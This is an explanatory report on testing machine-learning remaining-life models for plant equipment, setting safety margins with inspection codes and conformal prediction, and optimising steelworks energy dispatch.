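A test can be unfair even with data from many failures. A common mistake is to split the windows of data from each machine at random between training and testing. Windows from the same machine are so alike that a model can score well by recognising the machine. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (2025) isolates the effect of this leakage by keeping the trained model fixed and changing only the test set. A plant can run the same comparison on its own model.

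*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods for detecting fouling in a nuclear plant's cooling-water system. One of them, k-nearest neighbours, labels a new reading by finding the most similar stored ones. It ranked among the better methods when the team split the records at random into training and test sets. When the team instead held out whole groups of pumps for testing, one group at a time, its median recall (the share of real fouling records it found) was 81%, the lowest of the six. Median recall was 97% for a neural network and 98% for a decision tree. The random split had therefore leaked information about the test pumps into training and changed the ranking, although the best methods also worked well on unfamiliar pumps.

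The same study shows why detection of rare faults should be scored separately. When healthy records outnumbered fouling records five to one in training, the decision tree's median recall for fouling fell from 98% to zero, because it tended to label everything healthy. A model that labels everything healthy would still be right 83% of the time on a test set with the same mix.

A model can also appear accurate by relying on running hours instead of signs of wear. If every compressor in the training data lasted about 6,500 hours, the model can subtract the current age from 6,500 and ignore the sensors. It will do well on similar compressors and badly on any that wear faster or slower. *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions* (Zhang, Prakash and Tang, 2026) leaves raw flight hours out of its model for this reason.

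A model that has seen only steady full load may mistake the effects of part load, start-up or hot weather for wear or recovery, and testing in a single operating regime will not reveal this. The plant should score each regime separately, since a good average can hide a bad result in a rare one. Removing untidy records also hides weaknesses. Verbeke and three co-authors, in the volume edited by Ferreira and colleagues, report errors of about 3–5% of average life for a fleet of electronic devices, but they had kept only devices with few missing readings and no user interventions.

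These mistakes occur in industrial projects as well as in research. In the same volume, Eisinger, Glomsrud and Fackrell of DNV GL, a certification company, list the problems they found in five modelling projects, on subjects including wear detection and remaining life. Two projects had tested their model only on simulated data, and one had held back no data for evaluation. Three had no simple baseline, so nobody could tell whether the complicated model was worth having. Four had not established how serious the model's errors could be.

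### From the laboratory to real equipment

A model's accuracy can drop sharply when it is used outside the conditions in which it was trained. In their slides *Challenges in RAM&PHM*, Baraldi and Zio of the Politecnico di Milano describe a network trained on laboratory batteries and then applied to a battery in the field. Its relative accuracy (one minus the error as a share of true remaining life) averaged 0.24. A version that also learned from incomplete field records reached 0.87. The results come from only one test battery.

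Zhang and colleagues provide the most detailed test on real machines, using compressors that supply cabin air on commercial aircraft. They tracked wear through the surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the onset of unstable airflow. The margin shrinks as the blades wear, but speed changes during normal flying shift it about as much as thousands of hours of wear do. The team therefore used only high-speed readings and averaged them over many flights.

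They trained on two compressors from one aircraft, which had lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 flight hours, and tested on three others. The baseline model placed each compressor's age on a fixed time scale that suited the training pair. The improved model estimated each compressor's total life from the early decline in its surge margin and stretched the time scale to match. The last two columns give the average error in flight hours:

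| Test compressor | Total life (hours) | Baseline error | Error after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2: same aircraft, different position | 9,665 | 1,530 | 1,237 |
| S3: different aircraft, same position | 6,600 | 128 | 128 |
| S4: different aircraft and position | 11,300 | 1,952 | 761 |

A developer testing only on S3 would have reported an error of 128 hours for a model that was wrong by almost 2,000 hours elsewhere. S3 was easy because its lifespan happened to match those of the training compressors. Some of the gain on S4 came from switching from boosted trees to a Gaussian process, since recalibrating the trees cut the error only to 1,149 hours.

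The team then repeated the test on 18 compressors, each time training on 17 and testing on the one left out. The average error fell from 1,276 hours to 412, but recalibration made the forecast worse for two compressors, and four still had errors above 850 hours. Three of those four showed almost no consistent trend early in life. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this as a warning flag, because an engineer can see it before the compressor fails. They do not discuss the fourth, which had an error of 962 hours, as a problem case, so it is unclear whether the flag would have applied to it.

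These errors would be larger in service for two reasons. First, the model predicts the fraction of life remaining, and the team converted this to hours using each test compressor's actual total life, which is unknown while the compressor is still flying. For S2, the early estimate of total life was 21% too high, so using it would have made every forecast in hours 21% longer. Second, the histories end at planned removals, although the paper calls them run-to-failure records, so the model learned when airlines remove compressors, which may be well before they would fail.

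### A workable sequence of tests

A plant with few failures has to build its case from several kinds of evidence. For the compressor bearing, the work could run in this order:

1. **Split by machine and date.** The developer keeps some machines out of training altogether, along with the most recent year of data from all the others. Unfamiliar machines show whether the model transfers to a new bearing. The later data show whether it still works after changes in load, feedstock and maintenance practice.
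2. **Back-test.** The developer replays the held-back history day by day, gives the model only what the plant knew on each date, and logs every forecast. Staff often correct sensor records and work orders later, and a replay with the corrected versions is too easy. The team should fix the alarm limit before it starts.
3. **Run in shadow.** The model receives live data, but nobody acts on its output. Shadow running exposes late signals, missing readings and false alarms that a tidy archive hides. It also keeps the evidence clean. Once crews start replacing parts on the model's advice, they remove the very cases that could have proved it wrong.
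4. **Inspect removed parts.** Whenever a crew replaces a bearing, the workshop measures its wear and compares it with the last forecast. A deeply pitted bearing with a forecast of 200 days is an overestimate that the plant has caught without a failure. The workshop must also open some bearings that the model rated healthy, chosen at random. If it opens only the flagged ones, it will find false alarms but no misses.
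5. **Test on seeded faults.** Engineers fit a bearing with known damage to a test rig, or add a recorded fault signal to healthy data, and see how early the model responds. This lets them try dangerous cases that the plant has never had. A machined notch usually gives a cleaner signal than natural wear, so a pass here is weak evidence, but a failure is a strong reason to stop.

Shadow running has to last long enough to include start-ups, part load and seasonal changes. For slow damage such as corrosion, even a year may pass with no failure and little measurable wear, so the plant then depends mainly on inspection to check the life estimate.

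### Scoring old forecasts against today's reading

*Evaluation of Remaining Useful Life Prediction Algorithms*, presented by Roychoudhury, Sheth and Wassar at a 2026 conference, proposes a way to score a model continuously without any failures. The method treats today's sensor reading as if it were the failure limit and checks how well earlier forecasts predicted when the machine would reach it. It needs only past sensor data and the forecasts that the model made at successive dates.

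Suppose the pressure drop across a gas filter is 2.0 psi today. Fifty days ago, the model forecast that it would take 80 days to reach 2.0 psi. The forecast was 30 days too long, an error of 60%, so it fails if the tolerance is 40%. The method repeats this check for every forecast in a chosen period, optionally giving recent ones more weight. The score is the weighted share that passed, and 0.5 or more counts as good. The method also separately scores whether past forecasts of the reading itself came close to today's value.

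Roychoudhury and colleagues, who work for the oilfield technology company SLB, tried this on four industrial systems. These are the scores on one example date for each:

| Equipment | Forecasts of the reading (within 20%) | Forecasts of the time to reach it (within 40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas filter | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| High-voltage bushing | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Hot-oil heater | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Gas-separation membrane | 1.00 | 0.40 |

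All four systems fail the test of predicting time, including two that score perfectly on predicting the reading. On a slow trend, a small error in level becomes a large error in time. If a reading rises by 0.2% a day, a 10% error in its level shifts the time estimate by about 50 days. For the heater, every forecast fell outside the tolerance, and the model systematically overestimated remaining life.

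The choice of score therefore matters. Roychoudhury and colleagues tabulate a summary indicator for the last 30% of each record. It uses forecasts of the reading, and it ranges from 0.71 to 1.00 when recent forecasts get extra weight. A plant that tracked only this indicator would have seen four passes. The plant should also track the time forecasts, and count overestimates separately because the tolerance treats them the same as underestimates.

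The method assumes that damage only gets worse, that its mechanism stays the same and that the sensor is accurate. Roychoudhury and colleagues call a good score necessary but not sufficient, because wear may speed up near the end of the equipment's life. For example, a bearing can follow its forecast for a year and then break up within a week.

### What a few failures can show

If the model has given timely warning of all of 30 failures, its true miss rate could still be close to 10%, since a model that misses one failure in ten has about a 4% chance of catching 30 in a row. After n failures without a miss, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For larger samples, p is roughly 3/n.

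| Failures, all caught | Miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss in 30 raises the limit to about 15%. Sharma's maintenance rule caught 24 of 25 simulated engines that needed service, so its true miss rate could be as high as 18%. SIL 1, the least demanding safety integrity level, allows at most one failure in ten demands.

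A plant with two bearing failures a year would need 15 years to record 30. It can pool records with other sites, but the formula assumes that the failures are independent and resemble future ones. If 30 pumps fail in one summer because of the same bad lubricant, they should count as closer to one independent failure than to 30.

### The pipe that nobody measured

The 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery shows how a sample can mislead even when its measurements are recent. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), an operator found a pipe dripping at about 3:50 p.m. Inspectors told the group at the scene that the wall was thinning, but that data up to two months old showed it was thick enough to last until the next planned shutdown, in 2016. The group therefore suspected a local cause, such as a support rubbing against the pipe,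 and kept the unit running while firefighters removed the insulation to look. The leak grew, and the vapour ignited at about 6:30 p.m.

The ruptured piece contained 0.01% silicon, whereas the elbow just upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned much less. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times as fast as steel with more. The pipe's wall was originally 0.322 inches thick, and the default minimum was 0.11 inches. A component losing 0.0005 inches a year would take 424 years to reach that minimum, while a neighbour corroding 16 times as fast would reach it in about 26 years.

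More readings from the same points would not have revealed the problem, and a model back-tested on those points could have scored very well. Investigators took 12 samples from the line and an adjoining one, and six had less than 0.10% silicon. Before the fire, Chevron staff had recommended measuring every component.

Validating a life model therefore requires a list of the components it is meant to cover. For each one, the plant should have either a measurement or evidence that the component has the same material, temperature and flow as one it has measured. Where the plant has neither, the model should give no estimate, so that whoever plans the inspections can see the gap.

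### Checks after launch

Chevron's corrosion manual, which the Chemical Safety Board quotes, warned that gradual rises in temperature or sulfur content could multiply corrosion rates before anyone noticed. As conditions changed, a life model trained on the earlier ones would increasingly overestimate how long equipment would last, even though its software worked correctly.

The look-back scores can warn of drift. Roychoudhury and colleagues suggest that a score below 0.5 for more than three consecutive evaluation periods could trigger retraining, an expert review or an alert to the operator. Automatic retraining is the riskiest of these responses. If vibration has risen because the bearing is failing, a model refitted to the new readings may classify them as normal. An engineer should find the cause before the model is retrained, and the retrained model should go through the back-test again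 before anyone relies on it.

Sensors need separate checks for faults. A vibration sensor that has come loose may read too low, and the model will then lengthen its estimate of the bearing's remaining life. The look-back score may miss a slow calibration error, because the error affects both the forecast and the reading used to score it. Software can look for frozen values, impossible jumps and disagreement with nearby sensors, and a technician can occasionally take a reading with a handheld instrument. When a sensor fails these checks, the system should withhold the forecast rather than guess.

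A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether a reading lies outside its training range. Walker and colleagues trained several models to predict the temperature of a pump motor, using only records in which the cooling water warmed by 15°F or less, and tested them on 972 records above that limit. The 95% intervals of a random forest contained the true temperature in 43% of the cases nearest the training data and in only 4% of the furthest. Another model's intervals stayed fairly narrow, and the share containing the true temperature fell from 18% to zero. A third model's intervals contained almost every distant value, but only because they were too wide to use. A separate detector, which compared each record with the training data, correctly marked 94% of the records as unfamiliar. A plant can run such a detector alongside the life model and show its warning next to the forecast.

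Repairs change the machine that the model is tracking. After a bearing is replaced, the old trend no longer applies, but a partial repair is harder to represent. Baraldi and Zio give the example of steam generators in nuclear plants, where mechanical cleaning removes only some of the deposit. Their model combined plant signals, inspection reports and counts of past cleanings, and predicted the condition of 50 generators at the next inspection with an average error of 6.8%. The best model that used only one of these sources had an error of 10.7%. The plant therefore has to keep its maintenance records as accurate as its sensor data.

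New feedstock, higher throughput, a different lubricant or a replacement sensor can invalidate the original tests. The plant's procedure for approving such changes should require staff to identify the affected life models and return them to shadow running. In the meantime, the crew can inspect the equipment at fixed intervals, as it did before the plant adopted the models.

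## How much safety margin does a life estimate need?

Long before AI, plants guarded against wrong life estimates with a fixed margin, inspecting equipment after it had used only part of its estimated life. With a machine-learning model, plants can instead calculate a margin for each machine from the uncertainty of its forecast. The calculated margin can fit each machine better, but it will be too small if the model understates that uncertainty.

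### The half-life rule

The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes inspection codes that refineries and petrochemical plants use worldwide. API 510 covers pressure vessels, and API 570 covers piping. Clause 6.5.1 of API 510, which SAFTENG's *Pressure Vessel Inspection Frequencies* reproduces, limits the intervals between internal inspections and between thickness measurements to 10 years or half the vessel's remaining life each, whichever is shorter.

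Reliamag's *API 510, 570, and 653 Inspection Intervals*, a trade guide, describes a similar rule for piping. The time between thickness measurements may not exceed half the remaining life or a fixed maximum, whichever is shorter. The maximum is 5 years for Class 1 pipes, where a leak would do the most harm, and 10 years for Classes 2 and 3. The guide paraphrases the 2024 fifth edition of API 570. A standards shop lists that edition of API's *Piping Inspection Code* (2025) as current, with a 2025 addendum. For API 510, the guide uses the 2022 eleventh edition, but a Norwegian catalogue entry points to a newer one, so a plant should check the clause before relying on it.

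Suppose a pipe wall is 9 mm thick, the minimum safe thickness is 6 mm and the wall loses 0.3 mm a year. The remaining life is (9 − 6) / 0.3 = 10 years, so an inspector must measure the wall again within 5 years. The table shows what happens if the estimate is wrong:

| Case | True thickness now | True corrosion rate | Time until 6 mm | Inspection at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate correct | 9.0 mm | 0.3 mm a year | 10 years | 5 years before the limit |
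| Faster corrosion | 9.0 mm | 0.5 mm a year | 6 years | 1 year before the limit |
| Faster corrosion and a thinner wall | 8.4 mm | 0.5 mm a year | 4.8 years | About ten weeks too late |

If the predicted thickness is right, the rule still works when corrosion is up to twice as fast as estimated, here 0.6 mm a year. If the wall is 0.6 mm thinner than predicted, the rule covers rates only up to 0.48 mm a year. Two moderate errors together can therefore exceed a margin that would cover either one alone.

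The half-life rule is easy to overlook when a plant plans around its shutdowns. Inspectioneering (2017) gives the example of equipment with seven years of life left in a plant that runs for five years between shutdowns. Because the equipment is expected to outlast the run, planners may leave the inspection until the next shutdown. Under the rule, the inspection is due after three and a half years, while the plant is still running.

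The margin also shrinks near the end of life. When less than four years remain, both codes allow an interval equal to the full remaining life, up to two years. Equipment with three years left may go two years without inspection, and so may equipment with two years left, which then has no margin. In the case of faster corrosion alone, the inspector at year 5 would find 6.5 mm of wall and one year of life left. The code would then allow another full year before the next measurement.

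An AI forecast could enter this calculation through the corrosion rate. API 570 has inspectors compare the long-term and short-term rates, and an authorised inspector, in consultation with a corrosion specialist, selects whichever best reflects the current process. Suppose a model's forecast leads them to use 0.15 mm a year for the same pipe when the true rate is 0.5. The estimated life becomes 20 years and half of it is 10, but the wall reaches its minimum thickness after 6. The 5-year maximum for a Class 1 pipe would still bring an inspector in time, but the 10-year maximum for Class 2 would not. Halving the estimated life gives limited protection against a bad model, whereas a maximum in calendar years does not depend on the model.

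### One rule, very different risks

The half-life rule sets the interval, but the risk during that interval depends on how well the plant knows the corrosion rate. The same pipe has an expected thickness of 7.5 mm after five years. If the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.3 mm in thickness and 0.1 mm a year in corrosion rate, the standard deviation of that estimate is √(0.3² + (5 × 0.1)²), or 0.58 mm. The chance that the wall is below 6 mm by then is about 0.5%.

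If the standard deviation of the rate is 0.2 mm a year instead, the chance is about 7.5%. The estimated life and the inspection date are the same in both cases, but the risk is fifteen times as high. A margin calculated from the uncertainty would bring forward the inspection in the second case, provided the uncertainty estimate was correct.

### Random variation and lack of knowledge

Two bearings of the same design can carry the same loads and still fail months apart because of small differences in the steel, fitting and lubrication. Statisticians call this random variation aleatoric uncertainty. With more data, a developer could describe it better but not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data of the right kind can reduce it. The developer may have seen only a few failures, or none at the load the plant now runs, or may have chosen the wrong kind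 of model.

Many models measure only the random part. Sharma's network, for example, gives a mean life μ and a variance σ² for each engine. For an engine with true remaining life y, training minimises

(y − μ)² / 2σ² + ½ log σ²

plus a constant, with extra weight on engines near failure. A larger σ² reduces the penalty for a wrong estimate, but the second term makes it costly to claim a large uncertainty everywhere. The network therefore learns how large its errors tend to be on engines like those in the training data. Sharma reports that the resulting 95% intervals contained the true life in 93.5% to 95.2% of cases on NASA's simulated engines. Those engines all came from one simulation, so the result says little about an unfamiliar machine.

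Other methods try to account for lack of knowledge, for example by training several models and treating their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Robinson (2026), in *Remaining Useful Life Estimation for Aircraft Engines with Risk-Aware Prediction Intervals*, cautions that such a group can remain overconfident in new conditions if all its models share the same biases. The models may then agree closely on a wrong estimate.

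For aircraft compressors, Zhang and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which gives wider intervals for readings that differ from its training examples. They trained it on only two compressors, yet its 95% intervals contained the true value in 93.2%, 97.1% and 94.8% of the forecasts for the three test compressors. This is good evidence from real equipment, but each percentage summarises many related forecasts for a single machine, and three machines are too few to establish how often the intervals would fail across a fleet. Despite the good coverage, the forecasts for one compressor had an average error of 1,237 flight hours.

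### Calculating a lower bound

For safety, the most useful part of a prediction interval is its lower end, a life that the machine should outlast with a stated probability. Quantile regression estimates this bound directly. To estimate a quantile q at level τ, the developer trains a model with the "pinball" penalty:

- τ × (y − q) when the true life y is at or above q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) when the true life is below q

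With τ at 5%, the penalty is 0.95 for a bound that is one day too high and 0.05 for one that is a day too low. Raising the bound reduces the total penalty only while fewer than 5% of true lives lie below it, so training moves the bound to near the 5% point. The bound can be close to the estimate for a machine with a clear trend and far below it for a machine with erratic readings.

On new machines the bound may still be too high, because the model fitted it to the training data. Conformal prediction corrects it using machines that played no part in training. Suppose a plant has 39 such bearings, each with a known life and one past forecast, and wants no more than 5% of lives to fall below the bound:

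1. For each bearing, the developer subtracts the true life from the lower bound. A bound of 50 days and a life of 44 give a score of +6. A life of 80 gives −30.
2. The developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up, where n is the number of bearings and a is the permitted miss rate. Here that is 40 × 0.95, the 38th score, which is the second largest. Say it is +6 days.
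3. The developer subtracts this score from every future lower bound. If the quantile model gives a new bearing 31 days, the corrected bound is 25.

The reasoning works for a distribution of any shape. If the new bearing is the same kind of case as the other 39, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 places in the combined ranking. Its life falls below the corrected bound only if its score ranks 39th or 40th, and the chance of that is 2 in 40, or 5%.

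The method needs at least 1/a − 1 machines, where a is the miss rate. That is 19 machines for a 5% miss rate and 99 for 1%. A plant with two bearing failures a year would take about fifty years to collect 99.

### An unequal split of the permitted misses

A 90% interval may miss the true value 10% of the time. Standard conformalized quantile regression, which combines the two methods above, trains the quantile models to miss 5% of the time on each side and then applies a single correction to both bounds. Treating both sides alike suits maintenance poorly, because a life above the upper bound usually means an early repair, while a life below the lower bound means the machine may fail before anyone expects it.

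Robinson tested an unequal split of the permitted misses between the lower and upper bounds on C-MAPSS, NASA's simulated engine data. The lower bound received a third of the misses on FD001 and FD003, and a quarter on FD002 and FD004. Robinson chose these shares by cross-validation on the training engines, comparing the reduction in dangerous misses with the increase in interval width. Robinson reserved 30% of the training engines for the conformal step and corrected each bound separately. Gradient-boosted trees predicted the quantiles from statistical summaries of 30-cycle windows, and a separate model of the same type produced the single best estimate.

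| Subset | RMSE of best estimate, in cycles | Coverage (target 90%) | Average interval width, in cycles | Lives below the lower bound, standard method | Lives below the lower bound, unequal split | Permitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | 13.26 | 92% | 47.6 | 5 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 3.3% |
| FD002 | 15.37 | 91% | 50.7 | 16 of 259 | 9 of 259 | 2.5% |
| FD003 | 13.73 | 88% | 42.2 | 8 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 3.3% |
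| FD004 | 16.85 | 92% | 58.5 | 16 of 248 | 5 of 248 | 2.5% |

The total number of engines whose actual life fell below the lower bound dropped from 45 to 22, while the intervals became 2% to 10% wider. That trade-off is worthwhile for a safety-critical machine. Some of the gain may come from correcting the bounds separately, which the standard method does not do. The permitted shares add up to about 19 engines, so 22 is close to the formula's limit, and the excess on FD002 and FD003 could be due to chance.

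We might also expect slightly too many dangerous misses, because Robinson calibrated the bounds on windows from throughout each engine's life, with remaining life capped at 125 cycles. An engine that lasts 200 cycles spends its first 75 at the cap, where a lower bound is unlikely to be too high. These easy windows lower the overall miss rate, so the correction may be too small for worn engines.

The intervals are wide for planning. On FD004 they average 58.5 cycles, nearly half the capped range of 125. But they narrow as engines approach failure and signs of wear become clearer, which is when a planner most needs precision.

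### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal coverage is an average over machines. Suppose a plant has 90 steady pumps and 10 erratic ones. An interval method that is right for every steady pump and wrong for every erratic one has 90% coverage but is useless for the pumps most likely to cause trouble.

Robinson's results show a milder version of this. Coverage on FD002 was 91% overall, but 77% for engines with between 20 and 40 cycles left and 87% for those with fewer than 20. FD004, which has more fault modes, did better, with 90% and 97% for the same groups. Coverage can therefore fail near the end of life without failing everywhere, and the overall figure would not reveal it. These percentages treat misses above and below the interval alike, so they do not show how many FD002 engines had less life left than their lower bound.

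Zhang and colleagues suggest removing a compressor when the lower bound crosses a safety threshold, even if the best estimate has not. Suppose a crew needs 30 cycles to arrange a repair and acts when the lower bound reaches 30. The crew will be late if an engine has 30 cycles left and its lower bound is still above 30. The crew therefore needs to know the rate of dangerous misses among engines with about 30 cycles left. An average that includes healthy engines with more than 100 cycles left can hide that rate.

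A developer can calculate separate corrections for separate groups, such as machines with a short predicted life. The groups must be based on the prediction, because nobody knows the true remaining life at the time of the forecast. Each group also needs its own calibration machines, so at a 5% miss rate, four groups would need at least 76 machines in total, and preferably many more.

The other condition, which statisticians call exchangeability, is that future machines must resemble the calibration machines. A plant breaks this condition by raising throughput, changing the feedstock or fitting bearings from another supplier. The correction that suited last year's machines may then be too small, and the calculation will not show it. Robinson acknowledges that engine histories satisfy the condition only approximately, and that the effects of sensor drift, missing values and changing operations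 in a real fleet remain untested.

The standard method also needs the true life of every calibration machine, so it can't use censored records, such as those of machines replaced during maintenance before they failed. Calibrating only on failures, or counting each replacement as a failure, can bias the bound just as it biases a life estimate, yet the calculation still produces a nominal 95% bound.

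### The cost of overconfidence

A small error in the stated uncertainty can greatly change the risk. Suppose a model forecasts that a bearing will last 40 days, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 10 days. The 1% point of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the crew can limit the risk of failure to 1% if they replace the bearing by day 16.7.

If the true standard deviation is 15 days, day 16.7 is only 1.55 standard deviations below the mean, and the risk is 6%. The crew would have to act by day 5 to bring it back to 1%. The best estimate of 40 days is correct in both cases, so a score such as RMSE applied to the best estimates would not distinguish a model that gives a standard deviation of 10 days from one that correctly gives 15.

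Ignoring the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge can easily produce an error of this size. Independent sources of uncertainty combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If random variation contributes 10 days and uncertainty about the mean contributes 11, the total is about 15 days. A model that learns only the random variation would give 10 days.

The stricter the plant's target, the more damage overconfidence does:

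| Risk the crew intends to accept | Replace by | True risk if the standard deviation is 15 days | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Day 23.6 | 14% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | Day 16.7 | 6% | 6 times |
| 0.1% | Day 9.1 | 2% | 20 times |

The safety margin also depends on the shape of the distribution. A normal curve assigns little probability to very early failures, but a bearing that has shown only slow wear can seize suddenly. Even if the mean of 40 days and standard deviation of 10 days are correct, the chance of failure by day 16.7 could be as high as 16% under some other distribution. A plant therefore can't justify a claim of 0.1% risk from the mean and standard deviation alone.

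Failure records reveal the problem slowly. If the true standard deviation is 15 days, the model's 90% intervals will miss about 27% of the time, but there is still a one-in-five chance of seeing no more than one miss in ten failures. A well-calibrated model would average one miss in ten, so a plant that sees this result has only weak grounds for trusting the intervals.

### Keeping a fixed limit as a backstop

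The strongest reason to keep fixed limits is that their errors have different causes from a model's. A loose sensor, a change of feedstock or a badly calibrated interval can lengthen a model's forecast, but none of them changes a fixed date. An inspector can also check whether a plant has met a 5-year limit without understanding the model.

A plant can combine the two kinds of margin by inspecting on whichever date comes first. For the pipe with an estimated life of 10 years, the half-life rule sets an inspection at 5 years. If a model's lower bound is 3 years, the plant inspects at 3. If the bound is 12 years, the plant still inspects at 5. A false warning from the model therefore causes an unnecessary inspection, but false reassurance can't delay the inspection past 5 years.

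Critics of fixed limits reply that such limits waste useful life. According to Zhang and colleagues, the total lives of components of the same design can differ by a factor of three or four in a real fleet. Replacing every unit early enough to protect the shortest-lived ones would discard two-thirds or three-quarters of the life of the longest-lived ones. This is a serious objection to replacing parts by age, but a weaker one to the half-life rule, because a pipe that passes its inspection stays in service. The inspection itself can be expensive, though, if the plant has to shut down for it.

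Fixed limits can also hide risk. Inspectioneering's *Piping Inspection* (2017) explains that plants group pipes with similar service and damage, then inspect representative ones. A half-life based on those readings does not protect a component that the group does not represent. Low-silicon parts of the Richmond pipe could corrode up to 16 times as fast as their neighbours, far beyond the factor of two that the half-life rule allows. Thickness readings also cover only part of the problem, as Inspectioneering stresses, so a plant can take every measurement on time and still miss other kinds of damage.

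Both API 510 and API 570 allow a plant to extend inspection intervals beyond the default limits if it documents a risk-based inspection assessment, which weighs how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. A plant that wants to postpone an inspection because of an AI forecast should have to justify the delay in that assessment, with evidence about the particular equipment. The miss rate it should accept depends partly on the costs of early repair and of failure.

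API 510 gives an idea of how much evidence that might take. It lets an inspector examine a vessel from outside, while it runs, in place of a required internal inspection. If entry is physically possible, the vessel must be corroding at a known rate below 0.125 mm a year and have more than 10 years of life left. The plant must also have established how corrosive the contents are, including trace components, through at least five years of the same or similar service. Four more conditions apply, including that the external inspection finds nothing questionable.

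## How are energy schedules recommended and kept within plant limits?

Energy schedules need safety margins too, but on a much shorter timescale. A wrong corrosion rate can stay hidden for years, while a wrong gas forecast can lead to an overfilled gas holder within an hour or two. Energy dispatch software first forecasts what the scheduler can't control, such as gas production, heat demand and electricity prices. It then searches for the cheapest decisions that fit those forecasts and keep the plant within its limits.

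### From forecasts to a plan

At the Rio de Janeiro steelworks, Machado and colleagues based the converter-gas forecast on when oxygen blowing starts and ends and on the amount, temperature and silicon content of the iron. For the sinter plant, which bakes fine ore into lumps, they found no process measurement that helped, so that forecast extrapolates from past consumption alone. It may work well on an ordinary day, but it can't predict a stoppage.

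In the six-hour live test, the forecasts' average percentage error for blast furnace gas was 1.1%, down from 5.2% on historical data. The error rose from 3.8% to 10.7% for converter gas, and from 5.8% to 12.4% for the stoves that heat the blast furnaces' air. Machado and colleagues attribute the stoves' increase to irregular heating cycles. Another possible cause is that they split the historical records at random between training and testing, which can make an energy forecast look more accurate than it is, just as it does for a life model.

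The software then plans over a rolling horizon: it works out a schedule for the hours ahead, operators carry out the first part, and the software plans again from the measured state of the plant. Each new plan starts from the measured gasholder level, but it can't undo a decision such as shutting down a boiler that takes hours to restart. The quality of the schedule depends on both the horizon and the time step. SMARTER's *Deliverable 6.1* (2025), from a European steelworks project, describes an earlier tool that used static models and optimised only over a long horizon, so it could not cope with short events or rapid swings in production.

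### A small dispatch problem

Suppose a plant has one gasholder, one group of furnaces and one boiler that makes electricity. For each period t, the forecasts give the gas entering the holder (s) and the heat the furnaces need (D). The optimiser sets how much holder gas goes to the furnaces (h), the boiler (b) and the flare (f), and how much natural gas to buy (n). V is the volume of gas in the holder at the end of the period.

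- **Objective:** minimise the sum over all periods of c·n_t + k·f_t − p_t·b_t. Here c is the price of natural gas, k is the cost of flaring, and p_t is the value of the electricity that the boiler makes from a cubic metre of gas.
- **Energy balance:** H_g·h_t + H_n·n_t = D_t, where H_g and H_n are the heat in a cubic metre of each gas.
- **Storage:** V_t = V_(t−1) + s_t − h_t − b_t − f_t
- **Holder limits:** V_min ≤ V_t ≤ V_max
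- **Ramp limit:** b_t may differ from b_(t−1) by no more than R, because a boiler can't change its output instantly.
- **Equipment limits:** b_min·u_t ≤ b_t ≤ b_max·u_t, where u_t is 1 if the boiler runs and 0 if it is off.

Modelling a real plant takes many more equations. *Plant-wide byproduct gas distribution under uncertainty in iron and steel industry* (Jiang, Wang and Bogle, 2023) models a Chinese steelworks with three gasholders, four boilers and four other units that convert energy. The model limits how far each holder's level may move in one period and requires the mixed fuel to contain enough heat to burn properly. Its objective also includes costs for every start or stop, which wears equipment, and for letting a holder's level drift from the middle.

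That last cost has a practical purpose. If electricity is worth twice as much at 6 p.m. as at 4 p.m., the cheapest plan in the small problem stores gas until 6 p.m., and it may fill the holder to exactly V_max. Any error that leaves more gas in the holder than forecast then breaks the limit. If errors are equally likely in both directions, a plan that looks safe exceeds the limit half the time. Optimisation tends to produce such plans because leaving room in the holder unused usually costs money.

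### How the software searches

Mathematical programming solves the equations directly. If every relationship is a straight line, the problem is a linear program, and on/off choices such as u_t turn it into a mixed-integer program. The solver can report how far its best plan could be from the true optimum, and it can prove when no plan satisfies all the limits. However, engineers have to describe the plant in equations of a suitable form, and on/off choices can make the calculation slow. Jiang and colleagues used this approach. The control system in *Optimizing integrated steelworks process off-gas distribution* is a hybrid that uses machine-learned models of the plant inside two levels of predictive control.

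Evolutionary search starts with a set of candidate schedules, runs each through a simulation, discards the worst, and combines or alters the rest to make the next set. It works with any simulation, including one that contains neural networks. It does not prove that the result is close to the best, and two runs may produce different plans. SMS group, which supplies the Rio de Janeiro tool, Viridis Dispatch, says the tool combines machine learning with evolutionary algorithms.

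In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action from the current state. It learns by trial and error in a simulator that rewards low cost and penalises failures. Training is slow, but the finished policy runs almost instantly. Paizulamu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Knowledge-Embedded Safe DRL for Real-Time Dispatch of Process Loads in Industrial Microgrids*, measured 0.18 milliseconds per decision for their policy and 9.8 seconds for solving a mixed-integer program. Their simulated plant needed a decision only every five minutes, so both methods were fast enough. Speed would matter more in a larger plant, or if the software had to test hundreds of possible futures.

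### Savings in steelworks gas dispatch

The Viridis study gives a rare measured result from a working steelworks, a 17% cut in natural gas use. However, the test lasted only six hours, which is too short to separate the effect of the advice from ordinary changes in production. The figure also covers only one mixing station. Gas sent there can't generate electricity in the turbines, and Machado and colleagues don't report power output during the test, so the saving for the whole plant is unknown. Six of the seven authors work for Vetta, part of SMS group, and the seventh works for the steelmaker, Ternium.

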